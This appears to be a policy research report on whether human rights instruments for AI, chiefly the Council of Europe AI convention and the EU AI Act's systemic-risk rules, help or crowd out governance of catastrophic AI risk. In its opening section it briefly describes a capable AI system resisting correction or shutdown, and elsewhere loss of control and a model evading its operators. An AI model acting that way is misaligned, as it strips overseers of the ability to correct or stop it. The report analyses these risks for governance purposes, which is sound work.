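# Do Human Rights Rules for AI Help or Hinder the Governance of Catastrophic Risk?

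## The question and how to test it

Governments and international bodies regulate artificial intelligence through two kinds of instruments. A rights-based instrument is a law, treaty or procedure that imposes duties to protect human or fundamental rights, such as privacy, equality, liberty and life. One example is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which commits its parties to keeping AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A safety instrument aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and may be a testing institute, an export control on chips or a limit on computing power. For example, the United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, a government body that studies the most advanced models.

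Both families need diplomats, technical staff, money and political attention, all of which are scarce. Rights-based work may help governments deal with the gravest dangers of AI, or it may use up the people and effort needed to address them.

In this report, catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting social collapse or permanent loss of human control over AI. The concern centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" almost interchangeably, and they propose keeping "existential" for human extinction. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would count as catastrophic here, though it would fall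 well short of extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to such an outcome. In the first, people may cause a disaster by accident or use AI to build weapons. In 2022 researchers showed how easily a system designed to find medicines could generate thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known. In the second, developers fail to specify exactly what they want, and the AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with human interests. A sufficiently capable system may resist correction or shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running and gathers resources. A biased hiring program fits neither route, however many people's rights it violates. Both families cover mass death, since killing people also violates their right to life, and much of the disagreement comes from that overlap.

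### Many institutions and no hierarchy

No single body governs AI internationally. Political scientists call such an arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping international institutions that govern one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the idea in a 2004 article on plant genetic resources. Five years later, Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* turned from the causes of these arrangements to their effects. In their account, the lack of hierarchy matters because governments that disagree about which of two conflicting treaties should prevail tend to block any attempt to settle the matter, and each then follows the rule it prefers.

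Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) applied the term to AI in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They drew on an inventory that lists 166 AI governance initiatives from international organisations and 154 from national authorities between 2015 and 2021.

Alter and Meunier identify several ways governments exploit such a crowd of institutions. Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give the outcome one wants, as some governments did when they sought out the election monitors they expected to be most lenient. Regime shifting means moving an issue to another institution in order to change the rules in the first one. After losing ground on intellectual property in the World Trade Organization (WTO), developing countries encouraged the World Health Organization to speak up for public health, then used its statements to negotiate exceptions in the WTO. Strategic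 inconsistency means deliberately creating a contradictory rule in a parallel body. The same countries did this by promoting readings of intellectual property law that conflicted with the WTO's own agreement.

Institutions can also defer to one another, which Pratt, in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, defines as accepting another organisation's exercise of authority. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies did something close to this in 2019, when they committed to AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Pratt examined more than 2,000 policy documents on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring, and found that organisations which defer to each other tend to make rules on separate parts of a problem. Organisations with weaker members also tended to defer to those with more powerful ones.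 A division of work between rights bodies and safety bodies could therefore reflect efficiency or the wishes of the strongest states.

Overlap also has unintended effects. Election monitors competing for publicity clustered in capital cities, where the journalists were, and neglected the countryside. Yet the competition also brought in more resources, and some states that admitted monitors might have refused a single United Nations body. Alter and Meunier report an example from trade that is more worrying for the present question. Regional agreements settled the easier issues, which left worldwide talks with the hard ones and with fewer governments that had a direct stake in success. A rights treaty could in principle have the same effect on negotiations for an agreement on frontier models.

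One recent map of the field makes the two families look like allies. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions by the weight each puts on various principles, and placed them on a single scale:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act scores −2.0, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the international network of safety institutes −1.0. China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would admit any sovereign state and put development first, scores +2.0. Rights and safety are on the same side of that contest, but the formula adds them together, so a body that moved half a point of emphasis from safety to rights would keep the same score. The scale can therefore show which governments share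 a camp, but not whether rights and safety compete within it.

### One institution or many

Some scholars regard a regime complex as a failure to build something better. Victor and Keohane (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, disagree. They argue that a "loosely coupled set of specific regimes" can be more adaptable and flexible than any comprehensive regime that is politically feasible, provided that it meets certain standards. The Belfer Center's summary of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* gives six:

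- Coherence: the parts are compatible and reinforce one another.
- Accountability: there are standards for the actors, and sanctions for those who fail to meet them.
- Effectiveness: the rules are appropriate, and compliance with them is reasonable.
- Determinacy: the content of the rules is easy to ascertain, and certain enough to support costly long-term investment.
- Sustainability: the arrangement is stable enough that only a large shock would destroy or fundamentally alter it.
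- Epistemic quality: the rules fit scientific knowledge, the managers answer to those rules, and both can change when necessary.

Keohane and Victor judged that the climate institutions of 2010 ranked low on all six criteria. For rights and safety rules, coherence is the most direct test, but epistemic quality matters nearly as much, because a duty that made sense for one year's AI models may be useless for the next year's.

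*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) asks whether AI needs one umbrella body instead of separate institutions. It first argues for centralisation on grounds of power and cost. Separate institutions can work against each other for years. For example, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and its parties corrected this only much later. Each institution must also hire scarce machine learning experts, and poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to attend every meeting.

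The first argument against a central body is that it can be slow. In 1947 nineteen countries took eight months to agree a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, whereas the trade round that opened in 1986 needed 91 months to get 125 parties to agree to 38 per cent. A central body can also be brittle, and it gives lobbyists a single target. It must also choose between strict rules and wide membership, and the states that lead in AI are among the most likely to stay out of a body with strict rules. Forum shopping can help or hinder governance. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines moved to a new forum and obtained a ban there, but a reluctant government can use the same freedom to choose a forum that cannot enforce its rules. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body would be worse than fragmentation, and recommend watching whether the existing institutions conflict,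 coordinate and fill gaps on their own.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, oppose a central body more firmly. They call the present arrangement a weak regime complex and would strengthen it through shared targets, better information sharing, partnerships and ways to settle conflicts. They doubt that AI could have an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, gives reason to question whether AI lacks such bottlenecks, since American export controls on advanced semiconductors have shown that a state can restrict access to the computing power behind frontier systems.

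The dispute over centralisation matters for rights and safety because the director of a single body handling both could move staff from one to the other, and any trade-off would appear in its budget. In a regime complex, nobody has that authority. Each government decides separately which meetings its few specialists attend, and a new treaty takes resources from other work that may never appear in the same accounts.

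### Three positions

People make three claims about the two families: that rights rules crowd out work on catastrophic risk, that talk of catastrophic risk crowds out the protection of rights, and that the two support each other. Crowding out means that work on one problem reduces work on another.

Few published works argue that rights rules crowd out safety work. The closest ones point out gaps in current rules. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, observe that neither the EU AI Act nor the Council of Europe convention directly addresses the risk of human extinction. Chesterman argues that existing human rights norms and product liability laws can already deal with bias and ordinary safety requirements, but that the world lacks red lines against uncontrollable AI. One could infer that work on new rights instruments goes where it is least needed, though Chesterman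 does not draw that conclusion. A gap is also weak evidence of crowding out. Drafters may have left extinction out of a treaty because they spent their time on privacy, or because no government would have accepted a clause on extinction in any treaty that year.

Human rights rules crowd out the governance of catastrophic risk, rather than just leaving a gap, when both depend on the same limited resource. Cihon and colleagues warn that trying to centralise AI governance in a new institution could dilute scarce political attention and draw discussion away from experienced bodies. The same reasoning would apply to a rights convention if its negotiators might otherwise have negotiated something else.

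The opposite claim, that fear of catastrophe drains effort from rights, has many public defenders. The digital rights organisation Access Now makes it most bluntly in *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024), which says that "regulatory energy and focus continues to be drained by fear-mongering" over dangers it calls science fiction, while surveillance, online abuse of women and child sexual abuse material go unaddressed. Access Now also names other causes, including industry lobbying and exemptions for national security and defence, so it is unclear from its account how much of the neglect is due to talk of extinction. Its confidence that the risks would never materialise is now harder to defend. Chesterman reports that by mid-2026, concern about the cyber capabilities of new models had led the Trump administration to provide for voluntary government scrutiny of frontier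 models before release.

Roberts and colleagues add a motive, saying that large technology companies moved the conversation from the harms their products already cause to more speculative ones, and so succeeded in framing the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. They cite a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, which documents the complaint but, because it appeared before the summit, cannot show that the companies influenced the event.

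Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Such talk is supposed to do this through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they press for self-regulation, allows companies to focus public discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Critics have to show both that the talk causes these effects and that the effects cause the distraction, and Swoboda and colleagues find that they have shown neither. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and the extra money could fund work on both present and future harms. Executives are also not the only people warning of extinction, since academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the same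 public statement. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so readers may want to allow for bias. Even so, the critics do need to show a causal link, and so does anyone who says that rights rules displace safety work.

Some people on each side think that the two families support each other. On the safety side, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose building negative rights into AI systems. These are rights, such as those to life and property, that protect a person from outside interference. An international convention would list the protected rights, and a court-like system would rule on whether a behaviour infringed them. Developers would use those rulings to train AI systems to predict infringements and discard any plan that involved one. A system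 that reliably ruled out killing one person would also rule out killing millions. Bajgar and Horenovsky hope that people worried about present harms and those worried about future ones could back the same rules for different reasons. They offer no working technique, leave military systems aside and assume that future AI can foresee the effects of its actions. Their article therefore describes a possible benefit but gives no evidence that a rights instrument has yet delivered it.

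Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human existence. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues more broadly for using human rights law because it has courts, oversight bodies and treaties that nearly every state has joined in some form, and because geopolitical deadlock makes a new framework unlikely. Its main complaint is that AI principles neglect human rights. Many sets of principles never mention them, and only about 15 per cent of those that do use them as a framework. That complaint dates from when the EU AI Act was still a draft, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rights work had absorbed much of the available effort by then.

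The two families may also barely affect each other. Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that commercial AI and AI built for state security belong to separate political fields, and that cooperation in one seldom spreads to the other. If so, a rights rule for consumer products would neither help nor hurt controls on strategic systems. But the fields look less separate than Max suggests. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic clashed publicly over the company's request that the military not use its general-purpose model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. Chesterman sees the dispute as a sign that the civilian and military debates are merging.

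### What would have happened otherwise

The positions differ mostly over what people and institutions would have done without the instrument in question. Suppose ten officials draft a rights treaty, and four of them would otherwise have worked on testing frontier models. The treaty requires companies to file reports, and the information in them saves the work of one tester. Safety testing then has a net loss equivalent to three people.

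Now suppose that none of the ten officials was available for testing, perhaps because all of them are human rights lawyers in a foreign ministry. The treaty and the reports are the same as before, but the net effect is 1 − 0 = +1. Reading the treaty more closely would not reveal which case is true, because that depends on what else the officials could have done.

If the four testers spend two years drafting and then return to their old work, testing loses eight person-years. Reports that free up one person-year annually would take eight years after the treaty took effect to make up that loss, and the models in question would be long obsolete by then.

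Alter and Meunier put a similar question to each contributor to their symposium, asking what would probably have happened without the overlapping institutions. Nobody can observe that alternative, but budgets, staff moves, negotiating calendars and the positions governments took beforehand can make one version of it more believable than another. Some resources are also easier to divert than others. An official cannot attend two negotiations at once, but a second institution can use a legal definition or testing method without taking it away from the first.

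Four questions follow, and they apply to every case:

1. Who chose the forum, and why? A government that takes AI to a human rights body because it wants binding rules there is doing something different from one that goes there to avoid binding rules elsewhere.
2. Does anyone impose the same duty twice? Two reports on one model are duplication if they contain the same information for the same purpose. If the second report covers a danger that the first leaves out, the extra work buys something.
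3. Did work on catastrophic risk lose staff, money or time? An answer needs evidence that the resource could have gone to that work and would have done so.
4. Did tools or supporters pass from one side to the other? A test, a reporting channel or a legal power built for one purpose may serve the other, and a government or campaign group that came for the sake of rights may end up voting for safety rules, or the reverse.

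## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. This Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence also has human rights, democracy and the rule of law in its full title. The Council's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the first governments signed it that September. The treaty occupied dozens of delegations for about two years, so if rights rules take effort away from work on catastrophic risk, this is a likely place to see it.

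### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe (2024) adopted a treaty that requires parties to keep activities throughout the lifecycle of AI systems, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also put seven principles into practice: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Only the parties have duties under the treaty, and each decides how to regulate the companies and agencies under its authority.

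The treaty creates no new human rights. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) describes the treaty's aim as applying each party's existing obligations to AI, and a government may comply by keeping laws it already has. The report does not bind the parties, but it helps show what the drafters meant.

Article 16, on managing risk, comes closest to safety regulation. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must continue throughout the system's life and include monitoring, written records and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after any significant change. They must also take account of both the severity and probability of harm, so a small chance of mass death could justify strict measures. But Article 16 contains no threshold for computing power,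 no list of dangerous capabilities and no technical standard for the tests.

Each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The party decides which uses are incompatible, and it need not ban them. The clause concerns uses of AI, so it would be hard to derive from it a moratorium on training models above a certain size.

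The treaty's remedies are for people whom an AI system has affected. Where a system may significantly affect human rights, governments must ensure that relevant information is documented and given to the authorised bodies. Affected people must receive enough of it to contest a decision, and must be able to complain to an authority. These remedies suit someone refused a loan by an algorithm. They do little against a disaster that would kill the potential complainants, and people cannot use them to contest a decision that has not yet been made about them.

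One passage of the explanatory report bears on loss of control. It recommends that, where appropriate, human oversight should guarantee "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and that the system should respond to its human operator. Researchers who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown want much the same thing. But the passage is in the commentary on procedural safeguards for decisions that affect human rights, so it is neither binding nor a general rule for powerful models.

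A Conference of the Parties will oversee the treaty once it is in force. The parties can use it to exchange information, recommend interpretations, propose amendments and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference cannot inspect laboratories or impose fines. Each party must set up or designate an independent oversight body, so enforcement depends on these national bodies and how well their governments fund them.

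### HUDERIA, the impact assessment method

Article 16 sets out what a risk assessment should achieve, but it leaves the procedure open. In November 2024 the committee that had drafted the treaty published one, called HUDERIA, short for Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Impact Assessment. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that the Council developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre. Its use is voluntary, and it is open to states that have not signed the treaty. The method has four steps:

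1. Context-based risk analysis. The assessors describe the system, its purpose and the setting in which people will use it. They look for features that make harm more likely, and ask whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem at all.
2. Stakeholder engagement. They identify the people whom the system may affect, above all those in a weak position, and consult them about the harms they foresee.
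3. Risk and impact assessment. They judge each possible harm by its scale, the number of people it would reach, how far anyone could reverse it, and its probability.
4. Mitigation plan. They choose measures to avoid each harm or, failing that, to reduce it, and they provide for repair or compensation where harm still occurs.

The assessors then return to the earlier steps whenever the system or its setting changes.

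Suppose a city wants software that flags suspicious benefit claims. In the first step, officials would find that a false flag could leave a family without income. Claimants might then point out that people with irregular working hours look suspicious in the data. The officials would rate the harm from a false flag as serious, fairly probable and only partly reversible, since back payments do not undo an eviction. Their plan might require a caseworker to check every flag before any payment stops.

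A frontier model is harder to assess in this way because it has no single setting and could affect almost anyone. In the third step, assessors would still give a catastrophe the highest possible rating for scale, reach and irreversibility. But HUDERIA has categories for judging harm but no technical test of what a model can do, so assessors would need outside evidence of whether the model can help someone build a weapon or can evade its operators. A safety institute could supply that evidence. Governments have piloted HUDERIA, and about 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session in June 2025, though Hoxtell found it uncertain whether funding for this kind of work would continue.

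### What Article 3 leaves out

Article 3 sets the treaty's scope, and it contains four limits that matter for frontier models.

The first concerns private companies. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may include administrative and voluntary measures, according to the explanatory report.

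The second limit is national security. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. If a system has both civilian and security uses, the treaty still covers the civilian ones. The third limit is national defence, which is entirely outside the treaty because the Council's founding statute excludes defence from its work.

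The fourth limit is an exemption for research and development on systems not yet available for use. It does not apply if "testing or similar activities" could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Suppose the treaty is in force and a private company in one of its parties trains a model able to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The company has no government contract, keeps the model on its own servers and has not released it.

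Since the company does not act for a public authority, its government has only the looser duty to address private-sector risks, and much depends on the government's declaration of how it will do so. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, without listing activities. Ukraine has promised other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, a list that does not include training.

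The research exemption then removes most of what is left. Training on a closed network would probably be exempt, but the treaty would probably cover a test in which the model contacted real people or acted on computers outside the company. A lawyer could argue that training such a dangerous model is itself a "similar activity" that threatens the right to life, since someone might steal the model. The wording does not rule out this reading, but it would remove the exemption for any sufficiently risky research, and the governments that negotiated the exemption were trying to keep binding rules away from research.

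Some weaker provisions still apply despite the exemption. Parties must exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about AI risks, including risks that arise in research. But a government can share only what it knows, and the treaty does not itself require companies to tell it about these risks. The treaty also calls on governments to enable supervised environments for testing AI, and existing human rights law continues to apply.

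Releasing the model would end the company's exemption. The explanatory report states that systems which become available for use should in principle comply with the treaty, "including in regard to their design and development". A developer that expects to release a model therefore has a reason to document risks while training it. But the treaty would apply too late if the model caused harm before release, through theft, through escaping control, or through the company's own use of it. The treaty does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether letting the company's own staff use the model would end the exemption.

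If the company had trained the same model for an army, the defence exemption would apply even after release. The treaty therefore does least before anyone outside the developer can use the model, which is when safety researchers most want outside scrutiny.

### How the private-sector duties became weaker

Early drafts of the convention were stricter than later ones. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) compares the versions that the drafting committee made public. The drafts of June 2022 and February 2023 covered AI activities by both public and private actors. They defined "AI providers", "AI users" and "AI subjects", and gave AI subjects specific rights, including the rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision, and to know that they were dealing with a machine. The committee removed all of these provisions in the July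 2023 draft and did not restore them.

The first draft also sorted risks into levels. States would have banned some systems outright, and others if they were found to pose an unacceptable risk that no other measure could mitigate. The drafters removed these levels very early, leaving a duty to consider a ban. Stoyanova does not think that removing the levels in itself weakened the treaty. Exceptions to the EU AI Act's risk categories allow some systems in sensitive areas to avoid the "high-risk" label, whereas the treaty's general obligations apply to every AI system within its scope.

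The drafts do not show who asked for the changes. The drafting group met in confidence, and the Council does not publish states' positions in such negotiations. Hoxtell fills this gap with interviews and press reports. These are informative, but participants may remember their own side's motives as better than they were.

By this account, the United States insisted it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration's own powers mainly covered federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. The European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted the treaty to cover companies by default but let states exempt them. It failed, but it secured a requirement that each party declare how it will deal with the private sector. Many EU governments, including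 Germany, France and Spain, cared more about attracting signatories than a demanding text. A weaker treaty would change little for them domestically, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway.

Hoxtell describes the result as a victory for the American "opt-in" model, in which the convention doesn't cover companies unless a state chooses to include them. This slightly understates states' obligations, since no party may simply ignore private-sector risks. Stoyanova finds the two options in the final text hard to tell apart and argues that both place a positive obligation on states, meaning a duty to act to protect people. Stoyanova's reading is closer to the convention's wording. For a dangerous model, though, the two readings differ little in effect if a government can meet its duty by encouraging voluntary commitments.

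The two sides reversed positions on national security. The United States wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, partly to prevent governments with poor human rights records from joining while leaving those uses unregulated. EU member states had insisted on excluding security from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The United States gave way, so the EU is more responsible than the United States for the exemption that most protects secret government systems.

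Little of this was forum shopping. Governments had few forums to choose from, because most of the other international bodies working on AI offered only voluntary principles. The Council took up the subject on its own initiative in 2019, after studying the effects of AI for several years, and invited states outside Europe to join. American officials did see advantages in working through the Council. They hoped to agree on rules for government use of AI with other democracies, and to use the treaty in their rivalry with China, which did not take part. But nothing in the record suggests that the United States went to the Council to escape stricter rules elsewhere. It got its way by bargaining within the Council, where it was an observer without a vote but had leverage because the other states badly wanted its signature.

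### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty is not in force. On 23 October 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page in the Dutch government's public Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification, by the EU, on 15 May 2026. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June.

Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council, must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. The EU is not a member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three. At least three of the four ratifications still needed must therefore come from members. Fifteen members have signed in their own right, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Once the required signatories have ratified, the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month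 after a three-month wait. If all four ratifications arrived in December 2026, the earliest date would be 1 April 2027.

Several websites nevertheless report that the convention is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) names the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it, and gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. The Treaty Database lists no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed separately from the EU. Stoyanova also wrote in a December 2025 article that no state had ratified the convention.

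The United States signed the convention under President Biden, but Hoxtell considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. Negotiators weakened the treaty's duties for companies to secure the US signature, but if Hoxtell is right, the treaty will not bind the United States for at least the next few years.

### The EU's declaration

When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, adding that other EU laws may also contribute. According to Hoxtell, European officials knew during the talks that compliance with the Act would satisfy the treaty, and this guided their whole negotiating position.

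A company in the EU therefore does not have a second set of duties or a second report to file. The small amount of extra administrative work falls on the EU itself, which must report to the Conference of the Parties and send representatives to its meetings.

Deference, in Pratt's sense, describes the arrangement better. Article 27 of the treaty lets EU members apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, as long as they respect the treaty's object and purpose. Pratt found that weaker organisations tend to defer to stronger ones, but that pattern is hard to apply here because the EU's 27 states belong to both organisations and make up more than half of the Council of Europe's members.

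Deference saves effort, but it also means the treaty adds very little to the control of frontier models within the EU. Any duties a European developer has during training come from the AI Act or other laws. Some coverage may even be lost, because the treaty's general obligations extend to systems that the Act exempts from its strictest rules. The treaty could add more in countries with no AI law, where it would give the government a first set of principles and somewhere to ask for advice.

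### Did it take effort from a safety treaty?

The negotiations were certainly work. The drafting committee held ten plenary sessions, and an advisory committee had spent more than two years on preparation before it. All 46 members could attend, along with eleven other states and the EU, which makes 58 delegations. Suppose that each sent two people to every plenary, and that each session took five working days including travel and preparation. The total would be

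58 × 2 × 10 × 5 = 5,800 working days,

or about 26 years of work for one person at 220 days a year. The confidential drafting sessions would add to this. Spread across the delegations, however, the plenaries come to 100 working days each over two years. A foreign ministry would notice that cost, but it would not normally stop the ministry from joining another negotiation.

Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States also worked on AI safety while they were negotiating the convention. In late October 2023 the G7 group of large democracies agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Days later Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, where the participating countries adopted the Bletchley Declaration. The convention's drafters name both documents among those they drew on. Safety work may still have lost something, since a few officials may have had to choose between meetings. But Hoxtell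 names no government that delayed a safety treaty or moved staff away from safety work because of the convention.

In the better-documented delay, one rights-based instrument, the AI Act, held up another, the convention. Because the AI Act was at a critical stage, the Commission deliberately slowed the convention until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation did not begin until the following spring. More diplomats would not have given the Commission the political authority it needed in that period.

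The American position suggests that a safety treaty would have met the same obstacle. In 2023 the United States could not accept binding international rules for private companies because Congress had passed no binding rules for them itself, so it would have struggled to accept binding limits on how those companies train frontier models. The Council of Europe could not have produced such a treaty either, because its mandate covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its statute excludes defence. Most of the effort that went into the convention therefore probably could not have gone into a safety treaty. The claim that it crowded one out would be stronger if someone could show that officials with technical expertise in frontier models spent those two years negotiating the convention.

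The convention may still help safety work in a few ways. Its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD and closely matches the one in the AI Act, so governments can use the same term in several instruments. The preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues, and a protocol on frontier models could narrow the research exemption for the states that accepted it, although defence would remain excluded. None of this has happened yet, and the channel for exchanging information about research risks will not open until the treaty is in force.

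Human rights campaigners were the most likely allies for safety rules. Access Now dismisses talk of AI catastrophe as science fiction, but it was among the groups that wanted the treaty to cover the whole lifecycle of AI. It warned that excluding early research would let developers build harmful systems without scrutiny. Some campaigners also asked for compulsory impact assessments at the design stage. With those rules, the treaty could have applied to a dangerous model before its release. Government officials resisted because they feared that detailed rules on research would stifle innovation.

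## The EU AI Act and the dispute over systemic risk

The EU AI Act contains both rights rules and safety rules for frontier models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, but left the list of dangers that developers of the most advanced models must assess to a later document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and campaigners, companies and officials spent much of the following year arguing over that list. Rights risks and catastrophic risks were considered for the same places on it, so gains and losses are easier to see here than in the Council of Europe's convention.

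### Two sets of rules

The older rules cover AI systems, meaning products and services that use AI. The Act bans some practices, including certain uses of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It allows other uses but classes them as high-risk. Companies that provide high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights and check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Under Article 27, some organisations that use these systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the European branch of a digital rights organisation, notes that this duty applies only to public authorities and to private bodies offering certain kinds of service.

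Even these rules are only partly human rights law. The Act rests on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the Act's roots to product safety regulation. Protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated aims, alongside health, safety and a working market.

Articles 51 to 55 cover general-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many different systems. All providers of these models have duties on documentation or copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. Much heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces Article 55, under which the provider of such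 a model must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The second duty covers development, which the Council of Europe's convention largely exempts. Companies that sign the final Code agree to run lighter tests at set points during development, and to continue only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. A company training a model that could guide an amateur to a biological weapon would therefore have obligations before release if it meant to sell the model in the EU. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

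### The legal meaning of systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

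The conditions fit together like this:

systemic risk = specific to high-impact capabilities AND significant market impact (through reach OR through harm) AND able to spread at scale

The "or" joins two ways a risk can have a market impact. A risk must meet the first condition in either case, and most of the later dispute was about how strictly to read that condition.

Systemic risk and catastrophic risk overlap but are not the same. Mass discrimination by a frontier model could be a systemic risk even if nobody dies. A pandemic engineered with help from an outdated model would be catastrophic, but if every other model could have given the same help, the risk might not be "specific" to the most advanced models and so might not count as systemic.

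### How the list changed

Article 56 of the Act says that the Code should identify the type and nature of systemic risks. The AI Office chose independent experts to chair the drafting, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports about 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that does not sign must show this by other means.

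The experts published three drafts before the final text. All four versions list risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, and they use weaker wording for other risks.

| Version | Risks that signatories must treat as systemic | Other risks to fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may identify them |
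| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories must consider them |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Listed for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must look for them, and assess any that meet the legal definition |

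The drafters later removed two entries from the first list. In the second draft, they moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of human oversight, so developers still had to assess it. But in the third draft, they moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an appendix of other risks, along with privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

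The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives two reasons for removing risks from the list. The drafters wanted the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also considered some of the removed risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better: the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on personal data, the Digital Services Act on online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act on the largest technology companies.

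Critics described the rights risks as now "optional", which slightly overstates the change. A company still had to select any other risk that was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. But it decided for itself whether a risk met that test, and the draft no longer required it to set risk tiers for risks outside the main list. A risk tier is a level of danger, usually a measurable capability, at which the company must take further precautions or stop.

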